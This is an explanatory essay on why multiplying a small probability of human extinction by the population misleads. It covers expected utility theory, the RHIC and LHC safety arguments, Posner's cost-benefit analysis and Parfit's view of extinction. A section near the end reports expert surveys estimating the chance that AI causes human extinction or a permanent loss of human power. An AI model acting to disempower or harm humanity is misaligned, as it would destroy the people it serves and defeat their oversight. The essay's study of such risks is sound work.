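# Expected utility and small probabilities of human extinction: why probability times lives lost misleads

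## Expected utility and the expected-deaths figure

Human extinction would be the death of everyone alive and the end of the species. Some human activities may carry a small chance of causing it, and decision-makers need a way to weigh that chance against ordinary costs and benefits. The quickest way is to multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people alive, which gives the expected-deaths figure. Expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, requires a longer calculation, which often gives a different answer.

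A project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive has 8,000 expected deaths, the same as a project that is certain to kill 8,000 people. Anyone who ranks projects by expected deaths must therefore consider the two equally bad. Someone who ranks them by expected utility may agree, but only after making several judgements that multiplying probability by deaths leaves out.

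### From expected value to expected utility

An outcome is one way things could turn out, and its probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely it is. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the amounts at stake in each outcome, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The amount can be money, lives or anything else that comes in countable units. The expected-deaths figure is an expected value with deaths as the unit.

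Expected value can be a poor guide even when only money is at stake. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, an example included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, so by that measure alone everyone should be glad to pay 9,000 for it. Bernoulli thought a rich man would be sensible to buy it at that price and a pauper would not.

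To capture the difference, Bernoulli needed a measure of what money is worth to the person who holds it. A utility function gives each outcome a number so that the better gamble has the higher expected number. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. Suppose, for illustration, that the utility of a fortune is its square root. A man whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 94.9 if he keeps it. If he spends it on the ticket, he has an even chance of 20,000 ducats (utility 141.4) or nothing (utility 0), for an expected utility of 70.7, so he should keep his money. A man with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 if he declines and an expected utility of about 1,000.5 if he buys, so he should buy.

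The two men differ in marginal utility, which is the utility added by one more unit of something, given how much there already is. The poor man's 9,000 ducats give him a utility of 94.9, and the 11,000 more he might win would add only 46.5.

Economists often use utility functions with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), in which a single number, gamma (γ), sets how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. The utility of consumption c is u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or the natural logarithm of c when γ = 1. Setting γ = ½ gives the square root function, apart from a change of scale. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. At γ = 2, for example, utility is −1/c, which approaches zero as consumption rises but never reaches it.

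### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The square root was an arbitrary choice. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a utility function from something less arbitrary, a person's preferences among gambles. They started from four conditions, or axioms, on those preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has the formal versions; in plain words they are:

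- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, and either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A. A person who breaks this rule can lose money on a series of trades, each of which looked acceptable, and end up holding what they started with.
- Continuity: no outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it would put the person off a gamble that otherwise brings a modest gain.
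- Independence: if two gambles share the same chance of the same result, that shared part has no bearing on which of them is better.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

Continuity is the condition most relevant to extinction. Many people say they wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death. Someone who holds that no benefit could justify any chance of extinction violates Continuity, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

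Not everyone accepts the axioms of expected utility theory. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes four main challenges: unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. In *A Small Chance of Disaster* (2013), the philosopher John Broome thinks that the only sound way to justify the theory is to defend its axioms one by one. He grants that this defence is not watertight, but still holds that expected utility is nearer the truth than its alternatives.

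Even for someone who accepts every axiom, the theorem settles only how to combine utilities with probabilities, not what utility extinction has.

The standard method for measuring utilities gives the best outcome a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, then scores every other outcome by finding the gamble between best and worst that would be exactly as good. Here the best outcome is that nobody dies and the worst is that everyone does. If a chance q of extinction would be exactly as bad as the certain deaths of 8,000 people, the loss from those deaths is q. The project has a one-in-a-million chance of lowering the score from 1 to 0, so its expected loss is one-millionth.

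| Chance of extinction as bad as 8,000 certain deaths (q) | The one-in-a-million project, compared with 8,000 certain deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | one-tenth as bad |
| 1 in a million | equally bad |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 times as bad |

Three people who gave these different answers could all satisfy the four axioms. Ranking by expected deaths means choosing the middle row, and the theorem provides no reason to prefer that row to the others.

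An evaluator might choose the bottom row for more than one reason. They might believe that extinction is far more than a million times as bad as losing 8,000 people, or they might think it exactly a million times as bad but still want extra protection against the worst case. Broome traces the second reason to Frank Ramsey, whose twentieth-century version of the theory allowed utility to differ from goodness, so that a person could reasonably prefer a safer option with less expected good. Broome agrees with Bernoulli that utility should measure only goodness.

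Extinction scores zero on the scale just used, but it would be harmless only if it had the same score as the outcome it replaced. The zero point of a utility scale is a convention, as it is for temperature. Subtracting 1 from every score makes "nobody dies" 0 and extinction −1, and every decision stays the same. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change any decisions either. The meaningful quantity is the ratio of one difference in utility to another, such as the gap between nobody dying and everyone dying divided by the gap between nobody dying and 8,000 dying.

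The sizes of the gaps between utilities do matter, though, so ranking the outcomes is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If staying dry without an umbrella scores 10, carrying one scores 5 and getting wet scores 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the scores are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Similarly, two people can agree that extinction is worse than 8,000 deaths and still disagree about the project.

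### Four assumptions behind the expected-deaths figure

Expected utility gives the same ranking as expected deaths if the utility of every outcome is simply minus the number of people who die in it. The product of one probability and one population is then the whole answer only under these assumptions:

- Every death counts the same however many other people die.
- Nothing is lost beyond the deaths. The generations who would have followed count for nothing, and so does everything that people had built or begun.
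- No other outcome matters. The project's benefits in the other 999,999 cases in a million drop out, and so do accidents that kill a great many people without killing everyone.
- The probability is known.

An agency accepts all four when it converts 8,000 expected deaths into dollars using what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death.

Expected utility is linear in probability. With everything else fixed, the loss from a chance of extinction is the probability times the difference in utility between survival and extinction, so a two-in-a-million chance is exactly twice as bad as a one-in-a-million chance. But expected utility need not be linear in the number of deaths. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines three attitudes towards gambles with the same expected number of deaths. A catastrophe-averse evaluator prefers the gamble in which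 the death toll varies less, a catastrophe-accepting one prefers the gamble in which it varies more, and a catastrophe-neutral one is indifferent between them. Comparing gambles by expected deaths alone therefore assumes catastrophe neutrality.

Small departures from neutrality have large effects at this scale. Some of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich review treat the badness of a disaster as the number of deaths raised to a power. A power of 1 gives expected deaths. With a power of 1.2, the one-in-a-million project is about 16 times as bad as 8,000 certain deaths. With a power of 0.84, which Rheinberger estimated from people's choices about road accidents, it is about 11% as bad. The two results differ by a factor of more than 100. The road accidents involved between one and six deaths a year, so the estimate is no guide to 8 billion deaths.

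Rheinberger and Treich give two examples from air travel that suggest opposite answers on whether it is worse for people to die together. The US president and vice president fly separately. If each aircraft has the same chance of crashing, sharing one doesn't change the expected number of deaths, but it raises the chance of losing both leaders at once, which the country would find more than twice as bad as losing one. In the other example, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of them defective, without knowing which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves up, but flying together almost removes the prospect that some of them will be left to mourn the others. Both considerations apply to extinction, which would leave no one to carry on or to grieve.

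The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, posed almost the same question as the running example when he compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths. He thought losing about two-thirds of the US population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He therefore argued that the government should deal with the unlikely catastrophe first, but worried that in practice it would come last. In an earlier article, *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein had based his case for precaution partly on people's occasional failure to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.

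Surveys support the worry more than they support his ranking. Most of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich collected found catastrophe acceptance. In one, more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person than of accidents that kill 300. This is weak evidence about extinction, because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. The answers also change with the wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 and asked them to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. Of those who saw the results described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, compared with 28% of those who saw them described as lives saved.

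In *Valuing life*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (2024) distinguishes how people value lives from how they ought to. He describes two defensible models. In one, every life has equal value, as in the expected-deaths figure. In the other, each additional death counts for more as losses approach the point where a group or species would die out, because the last lives are worth more to protect than the ones before them. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for something close to this about humanity as a whole. People's actual responses often fit neither model. In one experiment Slovic describes, people said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. Most people would probably want to correct such responses if they saw them side by side, so it would be odd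 to base a utility function for extinction on them.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to gambles with known odds, such as lotteries. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the approach to choices where people have only their own degrees of belief. He proved that preferences that satisfy his axioms determine a probability for each event as well as a utility for each outcome. But a regulator may not have a single probability to use. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes a harm whose probability is between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000, in an exposed population of 10 million. If the harm is death, that means between 250 and 500 expected deaths. If the project's chance of causing extinction could be anything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, expected deaths could range from 800 to 80,000, and quoting 8,000 would hide that range.

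### When an unlikely disaster dominates the decision

None of these problems is a reason to ignore small chances. Broome argues that an unlikely outcome can matter more to a decision than a likely one, and gives the example of a fire extinguisher. A house will probably never catch fire, but a fire would be so bad that, even after discounting for its small chance, it may outweigh the price of an extinguisher. If it does, the owner should buy one. Broome gives no figures, but suppose a $40 extinguisher would save a $300,000 house from a fire that has a one-in-2,000 chance of breaking out. The expected saving is $150, so buying the extinguisher is the right choice even though the owner will very probably never use it. Falling marginal utility strengthens the case, because each dollar lost with the house would matter more to the family than each dollar spent on the extinguisher.

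Broome's main subject is climate change. He thinks scientists concentrate too much on the most likely amount of warming. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that the small chance of a catastrophe should be the main concern. Broome replies that this is true only if the catastrophe is bad enough to dominate after discounting, and that nobody can tell without working out how bad it would be. He rejects Weitzman's assumption that there is no limit to how bad it could be, because humans are a finite species on a finite planet.

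Broome then counts only deaths, and the catastrophe doesn't dominate the calculation. If it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening and would kill billions, the expected number of deaths is tens of millions. Citing World Health Organization reports, Broome also expected tens of millions of deaths from the climate change that was likely to happen anyway. The catastrophe can therefore dominate only if something besides the deaths counts. Broome suggests the people who would never exist, at least tens of trillions of them on what he calls a very conservative estimate. Whether their absence is bad is disputed. He thinks most people regard adding people to the world as neither good nor bad in itself, and anyone who holds that view and also finds extinction appalling has to explain how the two are consistent.

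The comparison depends just as heavily on the one-in-a-hundred chance, which Broome picked for the sake of argument. If the chance of 8 billion deaths were one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, less than a thousandth of the toll he expected from ordinary warming.

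## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

Unlike the one-in-a-million project, real projects don't have a known probability of causing extinction, and nobody can find it by counting past extinctions. Large asteroids are the easiest case, because craters and telescope surveys show how often they strike, whereas new technologies have no such record. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, estimates that impacts big enough to kill most or all people occur 50 to 100 million years apart.

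People sometimes supply a number anyway. Before the first atomic bomb tests, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion could set the atmosphere alight, and found convincing reasons why it could not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, looked for the source of that figure and found nothing in the Los Alamos analysis that could have produced it. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton made it up.

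### The killer strangelet

In 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York opened the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), physicists tried to estimate the probability that it would destroy the Earth. The collider would smash gold nuclei together at record energies, and some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei and might absorb them, growing until it consumed the Earth. Theory suggested that no such object exists, but physicists also wanted evidence that didn't rest on theory alone.

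*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) points out that the Moon's survival under billions of years of cosmic rays doesn't show that colliders are safe. A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving so fast that it would probably break up, whereas two beams meeting head-on could leave one almost at rest. The paper instead uses the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in interstellar gas, end up inside new stars and, if dangerous, destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. The paper calculates that the chance of making one is at most 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, that is at most 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned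 ten years.

Dar and colleagues called this a "safe and stringent upper bound" and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That doesn't follow, because if the risk were as high as the bound allows, running RHIC that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

Brookhaven's own reviewers made a similar mistake. According to Kent, the first draft of their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* described ten-year risk limits of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, a limit of 1 in 5,000 allows up to 1.2 million expected deaths. After Kent objected, the reviewers dropped the phrase and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. They also stressed that they found the theoretical arguments sufficient without the limits.

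### Kent's 120 deaths

Kent multiplied the bound of 2 in 100 million by 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He thought the government would clearly not have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who calculated the bound, called this multiplication "absurd".

Treating 120 expected deaths as equivalent to 120 certain deaths rules out catastrophe acceptance, which is a preference for a small chance of many deaths over the certainty of fewer when the expected number is the same. Kent assumed that rational people are risk averse, but the choices about road accidents that Rheinberger studied suggest the opposite.

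Kent asked whether the bound was reassuring on its own, and for that purpose he thought it right to suppose that the risk was as high as the bound allowed. He didn't claim that RHIC would kill 120 people on average. The true risk could be anything below the bound, and he accepted that it is "precisely zero" if current theory is correct.

To find an acceptable limit, he looked at British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted the operators of waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million a year. Kent took a typical accident to kill about five people, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Keeping extinction to the same expected toll requires an annual probability of no more than

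5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵.

The bound from supernovae, at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is about two million times too weak to guarantee that. (Whether anyone should act on probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁵ is a separate dispute.)

Kent presented 10⁻¹⁵ as a lenient limit because it places no value on future generations. He thought they should count, and a rough allowance for them tightened the limit to 10⁻²². But other choices behind the 10⁻¹⁵ figure make it stricter. It leaves out the benefits of the experiment, and Kent conceded that a cost-benefit analysis might show it to be too demanding. It also comes from reading the Board's rule as a limit on total expected deaths, although the rule applied to the individuals most at risk, such as those living near a site. Read as a limit on each person's risk, the rule would allow a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction, because everyone on Earth would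 face that same chance. That limit is a billion times looser than 10⁻¹⁵, and RHIC easily meets it.

### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, did include the benefits. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) has a calculation for RHIC, which the legal scholar Eric Johnson sets out in *The Black Hole Case* (2009):

| Item, over ten years | Present value |
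|---|---|
| Research benefits, at $250 million a year | +$2.1 billion |
| Building and running the collider | −$1.7 billion |
| Extinction: 1 in 10 million a year × $600 trillion | −$0.5 billion |
| Net benefit | −$0.1 billion |

On these numbers the collider was not worth running. Posner admitted that he had chosen the benefits figure arbitrarily, and thought it far too generous.

Posner's probability, 1 in 10 million a year, is no firmer. Parson describes it as an interpolation between the European physicists' 1 in 500 million a year and a Brookhaven figure of 1 in 5 million, and it is almost exactly their average. But both figures were upper bounds, so their average isn't an estimate of the actual probability. *The End of the World As We Know It?*, Hemel's article in the Harvard Crimson, gives Posner's figure as 1 in 10 million per decade, but only the annual figure reproduces his result.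 The per-decade figure would cut the cost of the risk to about $50 million and turn the loss into a gain of about $350 million.

The $600 trillion comes from valuing 6 billion lives at $50,000 each and doubling the total to allow for future generations. Studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs suggest about $5 million per life. Posner used a hundredth of that because he thought people would demand disproportionately little to bear a minuscule risk. Parson found none of Posner's arguments for the reduction persuasive, and Johnson objected that an improbable death is no less of a loss. At $5 million per life, the risk would cost about $50 billion and far exceed everything else in the table. If Posner had kept his $50,000 per life but used the European bound, the risk would have cost only $10 million.

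Johnson also tried $350 million a year in benefits and $35,000 per life, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have forgotten to double the loss to account for future generations, but the gain is still about $0.9 billion with that correction. Posner's method at least makes people ask what benefits a collider brings, but it can't settle whether to run one when such modest changes in the inputs reverse the answer.

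### When the safety argument might be wrong

Most physicists thought the exercise pointless because there was no risk to assess. John Huth, who chaired Harvard's physics department, told Hemel that the risk was "for all intents and purposes, zero". But he and his colleagues could be sure of that only if they were right about the physics.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

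P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. A safety report can supply only P(X | A). Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so replacing the one in a billion with the physicists' zero would change hardly anything. A project that appeared to carry 8 expected deaths would carry about 8,000, like the running example.

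A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, and even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Their corrected analysis put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

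Safety arguments about black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, also changed. Johnson recounts that in 1999 physicists said no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole. By 2001 theorists had described conditions in which the LHC could make one. CERN then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, but stopped relying on it after a leading expert questioned it.

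The other input, the risk if the argument is flawed, is much harder to defend. A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't create a way for the world to end. Ord and colleagues admit that for the LHC nobody has much idea what value to use, and the total depends heavily on it:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total probability | Expected deaths among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
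| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 16 |

A flaw could also mean that the report had overstated the danger, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. A more worrying objection is that the formula seems to rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, when there is no known mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. Colliders are different because physicists can describe a mechanism, however speculative. A second, independent safety argument would also help, because both arguments would have to fail before the unknown risk mattered.

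### Why the mean matters

An evaluator who can't settle on one probability can still spread their credence, or degree of belief, over several. Suppose they think ten theories equally likely to be true. Nine imply a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction and the tenth implies 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that means a 90% chance that the right figure is 8 expected deaths and a 10% chance that it is 80,000. The expectation over both is

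(0.9 × 8) + (0.1 × 80,000) ≈ 8,007.

The mean probability across the theories, about one in a million, is enough to calculate expected utility. This holds for any utility function, provided that extinction would be equally bad whichever theory was true, because expected utility is linear in probability. The median, one in a billion, is too low because it would stay the same even if the tenth theory made extinction certain. The upper bound, 1 in 100,000, is too high because it treats the least favourable theory as the only one. Expected utility theory has no penalty for not knowing the probability, although some people would add one, an attitude called ambiguity aversion.

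The tenth theory accounts for nearly all of the mean, so it deserves most of the scrutiny. Further work on the other nine would barely change the mean, but if the evaluator examined the tenth and lowered their credence in it from 10% to 0.1%, the mean would fall to about 1 in 90 million.

The mean probability for one year isn't enough to assess a risk that people take repeatedly. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), a response to Posner, contrasts a lottery with RHIC, which might never destroy the Earth however long it ran. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that RHIC's collisions are dangerous, and that dangerous collisions would end the world with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each year. The risk in the first year is one in a million, but the total risk can never exceed 1 in 1,000. RHIC was in its 15th year when *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*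 (2016) reviewed its record. On these numbers, 15 years without a disaster would lower the credence that the collisions are dangerous by only about 1.5%, and by less if a strangelet could grow unnoticed for years.

### What experts say about extinction

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no counterpart to the supernova record, so most published estimates come from asking people. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results, which came out in September 2026. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A year earlier the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

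The mean is higher than the median because of the high answers. With three versions of the question pooled, the mean was 18.2%, but the 49% of respondents who answered below 10% can have contributed at most 4.9 percentage points of it. An evaluator shouldn't simply adopt the survey mean, which gives every respondent equal weight. An expected utility calculation should use the mean of the evaluator's own credences, formed after judging how much each answer is worth as evidence.

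Multiplying 18.3% by 8 billion also doesn't give expected deaths, because the question covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks its forecasters' accuracy over time, asked a different question. According to Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, it asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, which most people could also survive.

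The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% when the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a similar question. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the wording and asked people to choose a range instead of filling in a blank.

Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from Roman Yampolskiy, though not all of them refer to the same outcome. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. In interviews filmed by the non-profit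 Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade itself calls its sample unrepresentative. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, thought 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported.

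Informed people sincerely hold these credences, which are far too high to treat as negligible. But the spread shows that experts in building AI disagree about where it leads.

### The change that a decision makes

To decide whether to approve the project in the running example, an agency needs to know how much the project would change the chance of extinction. Even a perfect estimate of the overall chance would not be enough. If the chance of extinction this century is 10% without the project and 10.0001% with it, the number to use is the difference, which is one in a million. Two people could agree on that difference even if one put the chance without the project at 1% and the other put it at 50%.

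Posner sometimes blurred the distinction between the probability of a catastrophe and how much spending could reduce that probability. To judge whether governments spend enough on a risk, he divided annual spending by the loss a catastrophe would cause and treated the result as the probability implied by that spending. For asteroids, $4 million divided by $600 trillion is 1 in 150 million. If the true probability was much higher, he concluded, governments should spend more. Parson points out that if nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however large the risk is.

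He makes the point with a simple model. Let E be annual spending, L the loss and P the annual probability, and suppose that P falls with spending in proportion to E⁻ᵃ. The sum of spending and expected loss, E + PL, is then lowest when E = aPL. Posner's rule, E = PL, is right only if a = 1, when doubling spending halves the risk. If doubling it cut the risk by only 7%, a would be about 0.1 and the best budget would be about a tenth of PL.

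*Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) imagines a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average, and asks how much different measures would reduce that toll and at what cost. Warning systems look worthwhile. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places the cost would exceed the benefit.

The size of a risk matters when a measure removes a fixed share of it. A safety rule that removed one part in 100,000 of a 10% risk would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, enough to offset the running example. The same rule would cut a 0.01% risk by only one in a billion.

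Some people at CERN and Brookhaven considered accepting the collider's risk if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent thought this irrational. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone now alive will die within about 120 years anyway.

The same distinction affects the case for closing RHIC, because CERN was planning heavy-ion collisions of its own. If such collisions could produce killer strangelets, and CERN would have gone ahead anyway, closing RHIC might only have delayed the disaster. The lost research would then have to be weighed against a reduction in risk smaller than the risk from RHIC itself.

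## Why the death of everyone can count for more than the sum of the deaths

An evaluator who has settled on a probability still has to decide how bad extinction would be. The expected-deaths figure includes only the 8 billion deaths. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) challenged this way of counting by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone.

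Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone would dispute that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to say that the greater gap is between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the gap between the two wars was "very much greater".

A simple count of deaths supports the majority view. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million, so the difference in deaths between peace and that war is 99 times the difference between that war and one that kills everyone.

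Parfit was thinking of what the 80 million could go on to do. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, such as the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, would regret all the happiness that extinction prevents. Others, who see little value in a sum of happiness but a great deal in science, art and progress towards a just world, would expect the highest achievements to come in later centuries.

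### A curve that is steepest near zero

Parfit's claim is easier to compare with the expected-deaths figure as a utility function over the number of survivors, n. The expected-deaths figure assumes a straight line, on which every survivor adds the same utility. Parfit's claim requires the first 80 million survivors to add more than the next 7.92 billion put together, so the curve must be steepest near zero. One curve with that shape is

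u(n) = ln(1 + n/10,000).

This curve is only an illustration. No evidence picks out the logarithm or the 10,000, and another evaluator could reasonably choose something else.

On this curve, utility is 0 if nobody survives and about 13.59 if all 8 billion do. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore lowers expected utility by 13.59 millionths. The certain deaths of 8,000 people lower it by almost exactly one millionth. The project in the running example is therefore about 13.6 times as bad as 8,000 certain deaths, or about as bad as 109,000 certain deaths.

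For any curve, the multiple is

[u(N) − u(0)] ÷ [N × u′(N)],

where N is the present population and u′(N) is the marginal utility of one more survivor when nearly everyone is alive. In words, it is the average utility per person divided by the marginal utility of a person today. On a straight line the two are equal and the multiple is 1. On the logarithmic curve, the multiple depends on the constant that was set at 10,000:

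| Constant in the curve | Multiple of the expected-deaths figure | Equivalent number of certain deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.2 | 146,000 |
| 10,000 | 13.6 | 109,000 |
| 1 million | 9.0 | 72,000 |
| 100 million | 4.4 | 36,000 |

Raising the constant from 100 to 1 million only halves the multiple, so the choice of a logarithm matters more than the choice of constant. The curve is also nearly straight except near extinction, so it makes Sunstein's one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths only about 1% worse than 200 certain deaths. He wanted a much larger difference.

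On this curve, as in Parfit's view, the gap between the two wars is larger than the gap between peace and the 99% war, but only about twice as large. Matthew Rendall, who also writes on the badness of extinction, mentions a much higher estimate, that the war with no survivors would be something like a million times worse than the 99% war. If so, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be as bad as the certainty of a war that killed 7.92 billion people.

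Parfit's claim implies a multiple of at least 1.98 on any curve that never gets steeper as the number of survivors grows. But a large multiple doesn't imply Parfit's claim, because the extra badness need not come from the deaths of the last survivors. For example, raising the number of deaths to a power of 1.2 made the project about 16 times as bad as 8,000 certain deaths, but it makes the war that kills everyone only 1.2% worse than the war that kills 99%.

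### Why the last survivors might matter more

The simplest reason for a steep curve is that any recovery depends on the survivors. Suppose that 80 million survivors would have a 90% chance of rebuilding civilization. The 99% war would then reduce humanity's expected future by a tenth, and killing the survivors as well would eliminate the other nine-tenths. If their chance of rebuilding were only 10%, the 99% war would eliminate most of the expected future, and Parfit's gap would shrink. Part of the dispute is therefore the factual question of how well small populations recover.

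Humanity's survival may also matter in itself. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, because of capacities such as moral thought, art and science. People who value humanity have a reason to want it to continue, just as people who value a language want others to go on speaking it. They needn't think that each additional happy person makes the world better. Frick's argument suggests that the curve jumps at the bottom rather than steepening gradually, because a few thousand people who could keep the species going would preserve humanity just as 8 billion would.

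Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), gives a reason that concerns people already alive. He imagines a world in which nobody dies early but no more children are born. He thinks many activities, including cancer research, would seem pointless there because people do them partly for those who will come later. His argument is more persuasive for a slow extinction than for a sudden one, because if everyone died at once, their projects would fail but nobody would live through the loss of purpose.

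### The total view and the person-affecting view

According to the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it, including that of people who may or may not come to exist. The loss from extinction therefore includes the wellbeing of everyone who would have lived later, as well as that of the people it kills. This makes extinction worse than the deaths alone only if those later lives would have been good on balance. If they would have been mostly miserable, their absence would make extinction less bad, and possibly good.

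According to the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The absence of later generations is no loss to people who never exist. On this view, the difference between Parfit's two wars is 80 million deaths plus whatever else those 80 million people lose, and the expected-deaths figure is roughly right. It could even overstate the loss. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts the years of life that people would lose, and by that measure each person would lose less on average from extinction as the population ages.

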